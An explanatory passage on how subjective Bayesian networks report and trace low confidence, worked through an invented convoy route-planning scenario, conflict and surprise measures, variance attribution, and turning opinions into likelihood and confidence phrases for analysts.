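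The uncertainty reported by these methods covers only the numbers in the tables. Van Allen and colleagues, who also assume that the structure is correct, suggest using the reported uncertainty to find mistakes in the structure. If an expert puts a probability at 0.5 and the network gives 0.30 with a margin of 0.04, one of them is wrong, and the arrows are a likely source of the error. With a margin of 0.25, the same disagreement would mean little. An analyst could run this check at the community centre by asking an experienced local officer what a quiet day means. The check requires an expert whose judgement does not come from the same records, and there may be no such expert for events without precedent.

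Share prices are also easier to work with than intelligence. Every variable has a value on every trading day, so the tests did not include the incomplete records that make rows depend on each other. A daily rise of half a per cent is not rare, and no one was falsifying prices to mislead the network. The tests did reproduce the shortage of data, with encouraging results. With 30 days of records, a subjective network predicted its own error to within about 6 per cent on both markets, provided its arrows were correct and the future resembled the past.

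## Why unusual observations lower the network's confidence

A subjective Bayesian network becomes less certain after an unusual observation because few of its training records match that observation. Suppose the peacekeeping force has 100 days of records on whether the community centre's gate was open and whether there was a protest nearby. The gate was open on 97 days and locked on 3, and the network has an arrow from the gate to the protest. When the gate is open, the network estimates the probability of a protest from 97 records, so the uncertainty mass is 2/99, or about 0.02. When it is locked, the network has only 3 records to use, so the uncertainty mass is 2/5, or 0.4.

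Tomsett and colleagues call the records that bear on a query its effective instantiations. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of a Belief Net Response* (Van Allen, Singh and colleagues, 2007) uses a similar term, "effective sample size", for a single row of a table, and includes the imaginary cases from the prior. In its example, 34 records match a row's condition, 8 with one outcome and 26 with the other. The prior adds one imaginary case for each outcome, so the row's distribution is beta(9, 27) and its effective sample size is 36, however many other records there are.

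The same idea works when the analyst reasons against the arrow, from attendance back to the faction's disposition. For two linked variables and *N* complete records, Kaplan and colleagues derive the variance of an answer *q* after an observation *e*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q)\approx\frac{q(1-q)}{N\,P(e)}$$

This is the usual variance of a proportion estimated from *N* × *P*(*e*) cases. In the earlier example, attendance was normal on 17 per cent of 100 days, which gives 17 effective instantiations. For a two-valued variable, an uncertainty mass of *u* corresponds to about 2/*u* − 2 effective instantiations.

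A rare observation lowers confidence only if there are few records of it. With 10,000 days in the same proportions, the gate would have been locked on 300 of them, and the uncertainty mass on a locked-gate day would be below 0.01. The uncertainty mass therefore measures a shortage of records rather than strangeness, though the two often occur together.

Van Allen and colleagues point out that, in a larger network, simply counting the records that match every observation is correct only if arrows connect every pair of variables. When some arrows are absent, the network treats some observations as irrelevant to some questions, so it can also use records that match only in part. In their simulations, error bars based on the simple count were consistently less accurate than those that took the arrows into account.

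### The route-planning demonstration

Kaplan and colleagues' 2018 paper applies this to a commander who has to send medical supplies from headquarters to a hospital. Two factions, the Capulets and the Montagues, live in the city. Route A crosses Capulet territory, Route C crosses Montague territory, and Route B follows the border between the two territories and passes the central marketplace. The force can see attendance at each faction's civic centre. A camera in the marketplace feeds a neural network that labels activity as normal or violent.

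The Montagues have the same numbers as the faction in the earlier examples. The full network has eight variables, and Kaplan and colleagues chose these true probabilities for it:

| Variable | Depends on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capulets friendly | – | 0.9 |
| Montagues friendly | – | 0.1 |
| Normal attendance at a faction's centre | That faction's disposition | 0.8 if friendly, 0.1 if hostile |
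| Violence in the marketplace | Both dispositions | 0.99 if both are hostile, 0.01 otherwise |
| Route A safe | Capulet disposition | 0.9 if friendly, 0.1 if hostile |
| Route B safe | Marketplace activity | 0.9 if normal, 0.1 if violent |
| Route C safe | Montague disposition | 0.9 if friendly, 0.1 if hostile |

The commander doesn't know these numbers. The force learns a subjective network from 100 days of records, which are based on human intelligence about the factions and reports on the routes and centres. The next table shows the network's opinion on each route as the projected probability that the route is safe, with the uncertainty mass in brackets.

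| Capulet attendance | Montague attendance | Camera | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | 0.790 (0.02) | 0.780 (0.02) | 0.220 (0.02) |
| Normal | High | Normal | 0.930 (0.02) | 0.920 (0.02) | 0.145 (0.03) |
| Normal | Normal | Normal | 0.910 (0.02) | 0.920 (0.02) | 0.585 (0.09) |
| Normal | Normal | Violent | 0.755 (0.19) | 0.260 (0.48) | 0.585 (0.09) |
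| Normal | Normal | Uncertain | 0.895 (0.03) | 0.855 (0.13) | 0.595 (0.09) |

Here, "normal" and "violent" mean that the camera's network assigns that label a belief of 0.95, with an uncertainty mass of 0.05. "Uncertain" means that it assigns no belief to either label.

Without any observations, all 100 days count, and the uncertainty mass is 0.02 for every route. If the camera is right, the true probabilities show how common each observed combination is. Normal Capulet attendance, high Montague attendance and a normal marketplace occur together on about 59 days in 100. Observing this combination hardly changes the uncertainty, and the commander can take Route A or B with a light escort.

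Attendance at both centres and activity at the marketplace are all normal on about 12 days in 100. When this combination is observed, only Route C becomes noticeably less certain. The Montagues' centre is quiet on 17 days in 100, and an uncertainty mass of 0.09 corresponds to about 20 effective instantiations. The projected probability that Route C is safe is 0.585, while the true probability is 0.48. This error is about as large as the opinion's standard deviation of 0.10, so the stated uncertainty was reasonable.

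### Violence on a quiet day

Violence in the marketplace is not especially rare, since it occurs on about 10 days in 100. Violence with normal attendance at both centres is. The overall probabilities of normal attendance are 0.73 for the Capulets and 0.17 for the Montagues, and the probability that both factions are hostile while both centres are quiet is 0.0009. The combination therefore has a probability of

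$$0.01\times(0.73\times 0.17-0.0009)+0.99\times 0.0009\approx 0.002$$

This is about 0.2 days in 100, so the force's records have roughly an 80 per cent chance of containing no such day.

Route A's uncertainty mass rises to 0.19, which still corresponds to eight or nine effective instantiations, but these come from days that only partly match the observations. The violence suggests that both factions are hostile, while the quiet centres suggest otherwise. Violence may have broken out although a faction is friendly, or the Capulets may be hostile but their centre happens to be quiet. Each of these should occur about once in 100 days, so the opinion on Route A depends heavily on two very small counts.

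Kaplan and colleagues attribute the uncertainty on both Route A and Route B to the shortage of such records. This explanation is incomplete for Route B, whose safety depends on the factions only through marketplace activity. If the marketplace were certainly violent, the ten or so violent days in the records would all count, and the uncertainty mass would be about 0.17 rather than the 0.48 in the table.

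The rest comes from doubt about the camera. Splitting its uncertainty mass of 0.05 equally gives "violent" a weight of 0.975 and "normal" a weight of 0.025, a ratio of 39 to 1. But when both centres are quiet, the true tables make a normal marketplace 57 times as probable as a violent one. Together, these ratios give a probability of violence of 39/(39 + 57), or about 40 per cent. The decision to believe the camera therefore depends on how rare such violence is, and the force has to estimate that from about one recorded day.

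The true tables also let us check the warnings. Allowing for doubt about the camera, Route A's true probability of being safe is 0.76, almost exactly the network's estimate. Route B's is 0.58, and the network's estimate of 0.26 is far off, so the high uncertainty there was justified. Route C's true probability falls from 0.48 to 0.41 because violence makes hostile Montagues more likely. The network's opinion on Route C doesn't change, and its uncertainty mass stays at 0.09 even though the error has grown to 17 percentage points.

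Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the commander would now choose between Route A and Route C, and might want a heavier escort. Route A is more likely to be safe, but its estimate is about twice as uncertain. By Pearl's argument, that extra uncertainty doesn't justify preferring Route C for a single trip that has to leave now. If the trip can wait, the uncertainty is a good reason to have somebody look at the camera footage first.

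### The unfamiliar dance

In the last row of the table, the camera's network can't identify the activity in the marketplace. The projected probability of safety is 0.91 for Route A and 0.92 for Route B if the activity is normal, but about 0.76 and 0.26 if it is violent. The system therefore alerts the commander that the camera is the source of the uncertainty, and the commander tells the staff to watch the footage.

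They find people performing a synchronised dance that the neural network was never trained to recognise. Local experts explain that it is an ancient ritual two tribes perform before attacking a common enemy. The commander sends the truck with heavy armed ground and air support.

The story is meant to show people and machines each doing what they do best, but it also shows how little the route opinions reveal on their own. When the camera is uncertain, Route A has a projected probability of safety of about 0.9 and an uncertainty mass of 0.03, so a commander who looked only at that opinion would notice nothing unusual. The warning comes from the camera's own opinion and from working out how much resolving its uncertainty would matter, which requires a method for tracing uncertainty to its source.

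The camera's network must also output low evidence in response to a strange scene, and benchmarks of evidential networks give little assurance that it will. If the network had labelled the dance "normal" with its usual confidence, the commander would have sent the truck down Route A or B with a light escort.

The scenario is invented, and Kaplan and colleagues deliberately simplified it for what they call a theoretical demonstration. They describe no real footage or trained camera network behind the camera's opinions, and no commander took part in a test. The demonstration shows that the two kinds of network can work together in theory, and what their output might look like.

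### An older check for observations that clash

Builders of ordinary Bayesian networks had looked for ways to detect unsuitable cases long before this. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, start from the idea that observations from a coherent case should support each other. They should then be more probable together than they would be if they were unrelated. The conflict measure compares the two:

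$$\text{conf}(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\log_2\frac{P(x_1)\times\cdots\times P(x_k)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_k)}$$

A positive value indicates a possible conflict. Calculating it takes little extra computation, because the network already produces all of these probabilities when it updates its beliefs. The true probabilities from the route example give the following results.

| Capulet attendance, Montague attendance, marketplace | Days in 100 | Conflict | Highest uncertainty mass for any route |
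|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, high, normal | 59 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Normal, normal, normal | 12 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Normal, normal, violent | 0.2 | 2.52 | 0.48 |

Violence on a quiet day raises both conflict and uncertainty, but they are different signals. When the Montagues' centre goes quiet and the marketplace is normal, uncertainty about Route C triples while conflict stays the same. A quiet Montague centre is uncommon, but it doesn't contradict anything else the force can see.

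Adding more records also shows the difference between uncertainty and conflict. With 100,000 days in the same proportions, about 200 would match the violent combination. The uncertainty would almost vanish, apart from any doubt about the camera, but the conflict would still be 2.52 because its formula uses probabilities, not counts. An analyst would then have a well-founded estimate for a day that is still unusual enough to check again.

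The conflict measure helped reveal a real mistake when Jensen and colleagues tested it on part of MUNIN, a medical system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. They asked the model's builder for a complete set of normal findings. The conflict for these findings was 23.3, and they used the method to trace it to one part of the network. The builder then noticed that he had given one value as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

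It is less clear how high a value should cause concern. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991) gives an example in which the measure is positive 55 per cent of the time even though the model is right. Large values are much rarer, and Laskey proves that if the model is right, the probability of a conflict above *K* is less than $2^{-K}$. This bound is about one in ten million for the wrong value in MUNIN, but 17 per cent for violence on a quiet day. A bound of 17 per cent would not cause concern, although the true probability is 0.2 per cent.

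A high value can also come from a rare case that the model covers perfectly well. Jensen and colleagues imagine that Sherlock Holmes's burglar alarm has gone off, while a seismometer that should register footsteps shows no vibrations. The conflict is 4.5. They then add a flood to the model, with a probability of one in 1,000, as another possible cause of the alarm. A hypothesis *H* can explain a conflict away if

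$$\log_2\frac{P(H\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)}{P(H)}>\text{conf}(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

For the flood, the left side is 5.6, so the flood passes the test. Its probability is still only about 5 per cent, but it rises to 84 per cent when Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain.

In the route example, no combination of the factions' dispositions passes the same test. The best explanation within the network for violence on a quiet day is that both factions are hostile. The observations raise the probability of this from 9 to 42 per cent, which gives a left side of 2.2, less than the conflict of 2.52. The commander would therefore have grounds to suspect a faulty camera, or something that the network doesn't include.

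The measure can also miss conflicts. In *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, Kim and Valtorta (1995) enter a positive palpation, a positive X-ray and diabetes into an invented cancer-diagnosis network. They regard these findings as a poor fit to the network's assumptions, because it associates a positive palpation mainly with women and diabetes mainly with men. When they compare the network with a model that treats the findings as unrelated, the conflict measure is negative, which indicates no conflict. It is positive when they instead use a simplified network that links each finding directly to the diseases. The result therefore depends on the comparison the designer chooses.

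### The surprise index and a network's self-confidence

A case can have a low probability without anything being wrong. *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) gives the example of two models of a fair coin, one for 5 tosses and one for 20. Any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 32 under the first model and about 1 in a million under the second, though both describe the coin equally well.

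The surprise index, which Habbema proposed in 1976, compares a case with the others that might have occurred. Jensen and colleagues define it as the total probability of all combinations no more probable than the observed one. A low index means a surprising case, and Habbema suggested a threshold between 1 and 10 per cent.

The route example has eight combinations of attendance and marketplace activity. The index is 100 per cent for the most common combination, 26 per cent when everything is normal, and 0.2 per cent for violence on a quiet day. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the index would trigger an alarm on about 6 days in 100 even if the network were perfect. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it would trigger one only for violence on a quiet day.

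The exact index is hard to compute because it has to take every combination of observations into account, and thirty two-valued observations have more than a billion combinations. Zagorecki and colleagues propose approximating it. Their program draws random cases from the network, calculates the logarithm of each one's probability, and fits a normal distribution to the results. The index is approximately the share of this distribution that lies below the log probability of the observed case.

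The index, presented at a symposium on self-confidence in autonomous systems, lets a network rate how well it fits a case without any outside check. An aircraft might have separate networks for its avionics, propulsion and sensors, and use those that best fit the current error messages. A military system might have one network for a routine interception and another for a hostile act, and use the index to find which better fits what the enemy is doing.

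The three-page proposal gives no test results. Its index counts only combinations strictly less probable than the observed one, so every sequence of fair coin tosses gets an index of zero, which is supposed to indicate extreme surprise. The proposal also recommends using the model with the lowest index, but by its own definition that model fits worst.

The normal approximation is also doubtful for small networks. It gives an index of just under one in a million for violence on a quiet day, although that combination occurs on two days in 1,000. The approximation should be more accurate with many variables, because the logarithm of a case's probability is then a sum of many terms.

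### What the network cannot notice

*Uncertainty-aware Artificial Intelligence for More Effective Decision Making*, a conference abstract by Kaplan, Cho and colleagues (2018), requires high uncertainty whenever an observation is not representative of the training data. A subjective network only partly meets this requirement, because its uncertainty covers only the numbers in its tables.

Laskey's analysis shows why this matters. Let ε be the probability, before any observations, that the network's background assumptions fail today. Let $P_a(x)$ be the probability of the observations according to the network, and $P_o(x)$ their probability if the assumptions fail. After the observations, the probability of failure ε* satisfies

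$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\frac{P_o(x)}{P_a(x)}$$

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something the network does not model is happening, and that all eight combinations are then equally likely. Observing violence on a quiet day raises this chance to 37 per cent, while observing the most common combination lowers it to 0.2 per cent. However, nobody knows $P_o$, since a designer who did would already have a better model. The conflict measure avoids this problem by using unrelated observations as a crude stand-in for it.

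If the Capulets and Montagues agree to ambush the convoy together, the network has no variable to represent their agreement. If they also keep to their usual routines, the force sees normal Capulet attendance, high Montague attendance and a normal marketplace. The network then gives a projected probability of 0.93 that Route A is safe, with an uncertainty mass of 0.02, a conflict of −0.12 and a surprise index of 100 per cent. None of these values indicates a problem, because the observations match the network's predictions. Laskey gives a similar example, in which an electronic interference device puts "ghost targets" on a radar screen and misleads a threat-assessment system that has no model of the device.

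MUNIN's builders tried to account for unknowns, such as an unlisted cause, by adding "other" states. Jensen and colleagues note that it is hard to choose probabilities for a state when nobody knows what it stands for. The builders instead fed the network conflicting data and adjusted its probability tables until "other" became probable when it should. This prepares a network for the kinds of conflict its builders thought of. Laskey considers giving each variable a second variable that represents the failure of its table, which would double the number of variables.

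**Wrong arrows.** The arrows determine which records count towards the number of effective instantiations. In the route network, Route A's safety depends only on the Capulets. Suppose they were friendly on 90 of the 100 days and Route A was safe on 81 of those. The network then assigns a probability of 0.89 to Route A being safe when the Capulets are friendly, with an uncertainty mass of 0.02.

Suppose the nine dangerous days were exactly the days when the Montagues were friendly too, perhaps because joint celebrations blocked the road and drew attackers. With an arrow from the Montagues to Route A, the network would use only those nine days to estimate the probability of safety when both factions are friendly. That probability would be 0.09, with an uncertainty mass of 0.18. Without the arrow, the network is confident and wrong, and more records of the same kind would make it more confident.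 An unnecessary arrow is a less serious mistake, since it only divides the records into smaller groups and makes the answers less certain than they need to be.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities in such settings may change over time, but their opinions give a record from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. Suppose the Montagues become friendly on 90 per cent of days instead of 10. Their centre is then quiet on 73 per cent of days instead of 17. Each quiet day looks only mildly unusual, and the network gives the same opinion every time. Under the old probabilities, five quiet days in a row would occur about once in 7,000 sequences of five days. Counting quiet days over time would reveal the change, but the network handles each day separately and so does not count them.

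Adding the new days to the records changes the network's estimate slowly if there are many old days. With 100 old days, adding 100 new ones raises the estimated probability of friendly Montagues from about 0.1 to 0.5. With 10,000 old days, adding 100 new ones raises it only to 0.11, and the uncertainty mass falls because there are more records. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes the same weakness in Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a new observation shifts a model's distribution over its parameters. As data accumulate, the model becomes "stubborn", and the measure can overlook rare but meaningful anomalies. Giving old records less weight would let the network adapt faster but would also discard some of the few records of rare events.

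## Tracing low confidence to its source

When the marketplace is violent and both civic centres are quiet, the network's opinion on Route B has an uncertainty mass of 0.48. If the cause is a shortage of records, the commander's staff could search old reports for similar days. If the neural network may have misclassified the scene, somebody should watch the footage. If the attendance figure for the Capulet centre looks doubtful, they should ask whoever supplied it. The staff can't tell which of these to do first from a warning that doesn't identify the cause.

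In 2018, Kaplan and colleagues still listed tracing uncertainty to its source among their future work. A system would have to isolate the observations that make each conclusion uncertain, then show the user the chain of reasoning from those observations to the conclusion. Their demonstration identifies the camera as the source of the uncertainty, but it doesn't include a general procedure for finding such sources.

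### The 2019 study and its case study

Tomsett and colleagues propose three methods for finding the reasoning paths that lead to low confidence in subjective Bayesian networks. They argue that situational understanding requires an efficient way to find these paths whenever confidence is low, because unusual observations leave few effective instantiations. Knowing the paths could direct data collection to the gap causing the low confidence. They evaluate the methods on a case study developed with professional intelligence analysts.

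The paper's abstract doesn't describe the three methods or give any results, and Özyeğin University's repository restricts access to the full text. The abstract therefore supports only the conclusion that the researchers had methods for this task and tried them on a problem that analysts helped construct.

Building a case study with analysts can make the test problem more realistic, but it doesn't measure how well they perform. To measure that, researchers could give some analysts the warning and its traced source and others only the warning, then compare what each group checked and how good their conclusions were. Tomsett and colleagues mention no such comparison in their abstract.

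### Splitting an answer's variance

With the delta method, an analyst can in principle trace low confidence to its source. The variance in Hougen and colleagues' formulas is a sum of contributions from independent table entries, so the analyst can rank the entries by how much each contributes.

The earlier example of a single faction can serve as an illustration. The probability that the faction is friendly on a quiet day had a variance of 0.0132, which came from three table entries. Suppose the force can collect *n* more records for one entry. If $c_i$ is that entry's contribution and $s_i$ its Dirichlet strength, the variance should fall on average by about

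$$c_i\,\frac{n}{s_i+n}$$

The table gives the results for this invented example, with the slopes held fixed.

| Table entry | Share of the variance | Expected fall with 10 more records | Expected fall with 100 more records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly disposition | 47% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Normal attendance on a friendly day | 12% | 5.4% | 11% |
| Normal attendance on a hostile day | 41% | 4.0% | 21% |

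Ten more records reduce the variance most if they describe attendance on friendly days, although this entry contributes least to the variance. The force has only ten such records, so ten more double its evidence. With 100 more records, the entries that contribute most to the variance are again the ones where new records reduce it most.

The records also differ in how long they take to collect. About one day in ten is friendly, so the force would need to observe for about 100 days to get ten friendly days. If it recorded both disposition and attendance on all 100 days, it would add evidence to every entry and cut the variance by about half.

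The ranking also depends on how a display groups the entries. Disposition is the largest single contributor, but the two attendance entries together account for 53 per cent. A display that ranked whole tables would therefore put attendance first, and an analyst who saw only the top item would see attendance instead of disposition, even though the network was the same.

A straight-line approximation can also miss effects that appear only when several entries change together. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give an example with two medical tests. Changing the probability of a positive result on either test alone barely affects the probability of disease, but raising both increases it steeply.

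Their alternative uses Sobol indices, which vary all the uncertain entries at once. If *q* is the answer, entry *i* has two indices:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i\!\left[E_{\setminus i}(q)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(q)},\qquad S_i^T=\frac{E_{\setminus i}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_i(q)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(q)}$$

Here $E_{\setminus i}$ is an average over all the other entries. The first index is the share of the variance that the entry causes on its own, and the second adds the share that it causes jointly with others.

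Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli tested this on a network of 15 variables learned from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the pandemic. They ranked 55 uncertain entries by slope and by each index. They gave every entry the same variance, so ranking by slope is the same as ranking by delta-method contribution. This simpler ranking agreed only moderately with the index rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for the first index and 0.46 for the second, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

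The test probably exaggerates the problem for networks with a reasonable amount of data. It used a variance of 0.02, which for a probability of 0.03 implies a Dirichlet strength below 1, whereas even a uniform prior with no records has a strength of 2. Straight-line approximations work worst with distributions this wide. The full calculation is also practical, since it took less than 14 seconds on average for each of the eight networks tested. But it assumes that the errors in different entries are independent, which is not true when the training records are incomplete.

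### One unfamiliar feature or a new combination

Sometimes a single feature explains the low confidence. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes an enemy vehicle with a camouflage pattern that is missing from the training images. Adding pictures of that pattern to the training set would fill the gap.

Violence on a quiet day is different because violence and quiet days are each familiar, and only the combination is rare. Collecting more examples of violence in general would mostly add examples from days when the centres were busy.

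The conflict measure of Jensen and colleagues can show which observations fit together worst, because the total conflict splits into parts. For three observations,

$$\text{conf}(x,y,z)=\text{conf}(x,z)+\text{conf}(xz,\,y)$$

where *xz* means that *x* and *z* both occur. With the true probabilities from the route example, quiet Capulets and a violent marketplace have a conflict of 2.15. Adding the quiet Montagues contributes only another 0.37, for a total of 2.52. The Montagues and the marketplace alone have a conflict of 0.67. The staff should therefore start by checking the Capulet attendance figure and the camera. The calculation can't tell them which is wrong, or whether both are right and the day is simply one that the model doesn't cover.

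Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar split for ensembles of neural networks in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*. They use an existing explanation method to divide each network's output among the input features. The variance of the outputs then equals the sum of the variances of these contributions and the covariances between them.

Suppose two networks calculate a danger score from the crowd and the smoke in a picture. The first adds 3 for the crowd and 2 for the smoke, giving 5. The second adds 1 and 0, giving 1. The scores have a variance of 4, of which 1 comes from the crowd, 1 from the smoke and 2 from the pair. The pair contributes because the network that gives the crowd a higher score also gives the smoke a higher score. A familiar combination can also produce a large pair term, so a large term is a reason to look at the two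 features together but doesn't prove that the combination is new.

Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, leaving out all pictures of people in hats. When they showed the networks such pictures, explanations of the networks' uncertainty identified the hat as a main source. Further training on the missing pictures reduced the hat's contribution and raised accuracy from 98.0 to 98.3 per cent. A test with eyeglasses gave similar results. An analyst would want this kind of targeted data collection, but the researchers examined the 100 pictures whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training, so the conditions favoured the method.

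In their other example, a storm over Germany in February 2020 produced extremely high wind power, and an ensemble trained on 2019 data became very uncertain about the next day's electricity prices. Some of the strongest pair terms linked high renewable production with low demand around midnight. The researchers therefore examined demand minus renewable production and found that, over the whole month, uncertainty tended to be higher when this difference was low.

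A heat map that colours each feature by its own contribution does not show the contributions of pairs of features. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reconstructs a patient's data and scores each feature by its reconstruction error, which also leaves out pairs. An analyst using either display could see that several readings are doubtful without learning that the problem is their combination.

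Deception can also produce readings that look normal one at a time. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) describes an attacker who takes over one sensor and replays its data from an earlier day, so its readings no longer vary with those of the other sensors as they should. The test therefore checks whether each sensor's distribution, given all the other readings, has changed. To save computation, it compares how the logarithm of the estimated probability density changes with each reading, which gives a result for every sensor in one pass.

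This could help a force decide which feed to inspect. It needs a series of readings rather than a single odd one, and it assumes the attacker controls only some of the sensors. A real change in the factions' behaviour could also trigger it, so a positive result is a reason to inspect the sensor before discarding its data.

### When the explanation is wrong

An incorrect explanation can be worse than a warning with no explanation, because it leads people to check the wrong thing. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of uncertainty identify a feature that the researchers had deliberately made unusual. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, they took data on wines with 11 measurements each, moved one measurement four standard deviations from its average, and checked whether it rose in the ranking of sources of uncertainty.

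The altered measurement rose in the ranking, as expected, with three methods that trace the calculation through the network. It fell on average with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that test changes to the input. The researchers had expected these two to do badly, because random sampling breaks the assumptions behind the study's way of calculating explanations. When they inverted patches of each handwritten digit, however, the altered areas fell in the ranking with all four methods tested. Schiller and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can misdirect data collection and human review.

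Explanations of the prediction itself can also be unreliable. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment that added random noise features to several data sets. The explanations gave these irrelevant features much more weight when epistemic uncertainty was high. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends withholding feature explanations in such cases and telling the user that the model lacks training. This gives the analyst little more than a bare warning, but it avoids a false lead.

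There is some evidence that a good explanation helps people understand a model's uncertainty. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) describes a method that changes an uncertain input until the model becomes confident, so the user can compare the two versions. In a user study with law-school and criminal-justice data, participants predicted whether the model would be certain about new cases. They were right 82 per cent of the time with this method, 62 per cent with comparison cases chosen by a person or at random, and 53 per cent with a gradient-based method. Participants predicted the model's behaviour, which is easier to score than an analyst's judgement about what to investigate.

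### When the largest source is the wrong target

Even a correct ranking doesn't account for the resources and risks involved in collecting data. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) handles these either by subtracting a penalty for each observation from its benefit or by choosing observations within a fixed budget. For instance, a solar-powered sensor has limited energy each day. The resources and risks can also depend on the unknown state of the world, as when the risk of a medical test depends on the patient's illness. Similarly, a patrol sent to count people at a community centre is in more danger if the faction is hostile.

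*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) divides the entropy of a prediction among the input features. Entropy includes uncertainty from chance, so a feature can account for a large share of it even when collecting more data would not reduce that share.

Collecting data may also leave the decision unchanged. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) shows that some observations are irrelevant to a given decision, so making them does not affect its value. Others are relevant but very unlikely to change the choice. In Kaplan and colleagues' example, Route C has the most uncertain opinion when both centres and the marketplace are normal. But its projected probability of safety, 0.585, would have to rise by more than three standard deviations to overtake Route A's 0.91, so more records on the Montagues would almost certainly not change the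 choice of route.

The camera's uncertainty about the dance seems a better target, but its value also depends on the decision. Without watching the footage, the commander would choose Route A, with a projected probability of safety of 0.895. The opinions in the table imply that the network gives violence a probability of about 10 per cent. If the footage showed normal activity, Route B would be slightly better, at 0.92. If it showed violence, Route A would still be best, at 0.755. The average over these two outcomes is

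$$0.9\times 0.92+0.1\times 0.755\approx 0.90$$

Watching the footage would therefore improve the chance of a safe journey by less than one percentage point if the commander could change only the route. The footage is more useful for choosing the escort, because seeing violence in it would raise the estimated danger on Route A from 9 to about 25 per cent.

This calculation still leaves out what the staff found in the story. The network's only values for the marketplace are "normal" and "violent", so the calculation can't include the benefit of discovering that the crowd is performing a ritual before an attack.

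## Putting machine confidence into words for an analyst

An opinion such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) means little to an analyst with no training in statistics. Braines and colleagues therefore turn each opinion into two phrases, one for how likely an event is and one for how much confidence the evidence supports. In their example from the German stock market, when Bayer's share price changes, there is "high confidence" that Henkel's is "very likely" to change. Intelligence services use almost the same words but mean something different by "confidence".

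### A triangle of labels

The labels come from subjective logic. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) lists nine for likelihood, from "absolutely not" through "chances about even" to "absolutely", and five for confidence: none, low, some, high and total.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty mass add up to one, so every opinion is a point in a triangle. The two bottom corners stand for full belief and full disbelief, and the top corner stands for no evidence. A point's height is its uncertainty mass, which sets the confidence label. If the base rate is one half, the point's horizontal position is the projected probability, which sets the likelihood label.

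Nine labels and five labels make 45 pairs, but the triangle narrows towards the top and has room for only 25. Braines and colleagues' drawing has seven likelihood labels at high confidence, three at low confidence and one at no confidence. This follows from the formula for the projected probability *P*. With a base rate *a* and an uncertainty mass *u*,

$$a\,u\;\le\;P\;\le\;1-(1-a)\,u$$

If *a* is one half and *u* is 0.7, *P* must lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so an event can't be "very likely" with low confidence.

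The table shows four translations from Braines and colleagues' interface mock-up. The number of cases is the amount of evidence that each uncertainty mass implies.

| Opinion | Projected probability | Cases | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.85 | 18 | High | Very likely |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.35 | 18 | High | Somewhat unlikely |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.55 | 0.9 | Low | Somewhat likely |
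| (0.1, 0.05, 0.85) | 0.525 | 0.4 | Low | Somewhat likely |

Braines and colleagues call the translation "lossy". The last two opinions get identical phrases, although one has more than twice as much evidence as the other. The phrases also leave out where the uncertainty comes from. For Route B in the supply example, they would show the commander that confidence is limited, but not that the camera is the source of much of the doubt.

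The right label also depends on the base rate, which skews the columns of the triangle. In Jøsang's example, 1 per cent of patients have tuberculosis. If the uncertainty mass of a doctor's opinion is 0.7, the probability of infection can be at most 0.31, so the doctor can call a patient probably uninfected but not probably infected.

Braines and colleagues' triangle assumes a base rate of one half, which suits share prices better than rare events. If an analyst asks about an attack and the network has no relevant records, the triangle gives the labels "no confidence" and "chances about even". A reader could easily read this as a 50% risk of an event that happens on one day in 1,000.

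### The mock-up interface and its three readers

The mock-up shows a conversation next to a graph of eight German companies, with arrows for the dependencies between their share prices. A user can type six commands.

| Command | Answer in the mock-up |
|---|---|
| Explain | Lists the companies and explains what an arrow means |
| Explain a company | Names the company it depends on, with likelihood and confidence phrases for each case |
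| Explain a company in detail | Adds the three numbers of each opinion and what they stand for |
| What happens if two prices change? | Gives likelihood and confidence phrases for other companies |
| What happens in detail if two prices change? | Adds the numbers |
| One company depends on another | Confirms the names, adds an arrow and recalculates the opinions |

The last command lets people contribute knowledge that the data lack. In the example, a user types that Bayer depends on Daimler. The interface asks whether the user means the companies' shares and, after a "yes", draws a red arrow without checking the claim against the records. Braines and colleagues recognise that an arrow the data don't support could mean that the user knows something the data don't cover, that the user is wrong, or that the data are incomplete, biased or corrupted. Since arrows determine which records count,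 a user's mistake could change both the answers and the stated confidence.

Three people at Cardiff University evaluated the mock-up: an expert in probabilistic inference, a mature PhD student with years of experience in software companies and a basic understanding of such methods, and a sociologist with little or no experience of them. They received a written briefing and pictures of the interface, because Braines and colleagues were still developing the first prototype.

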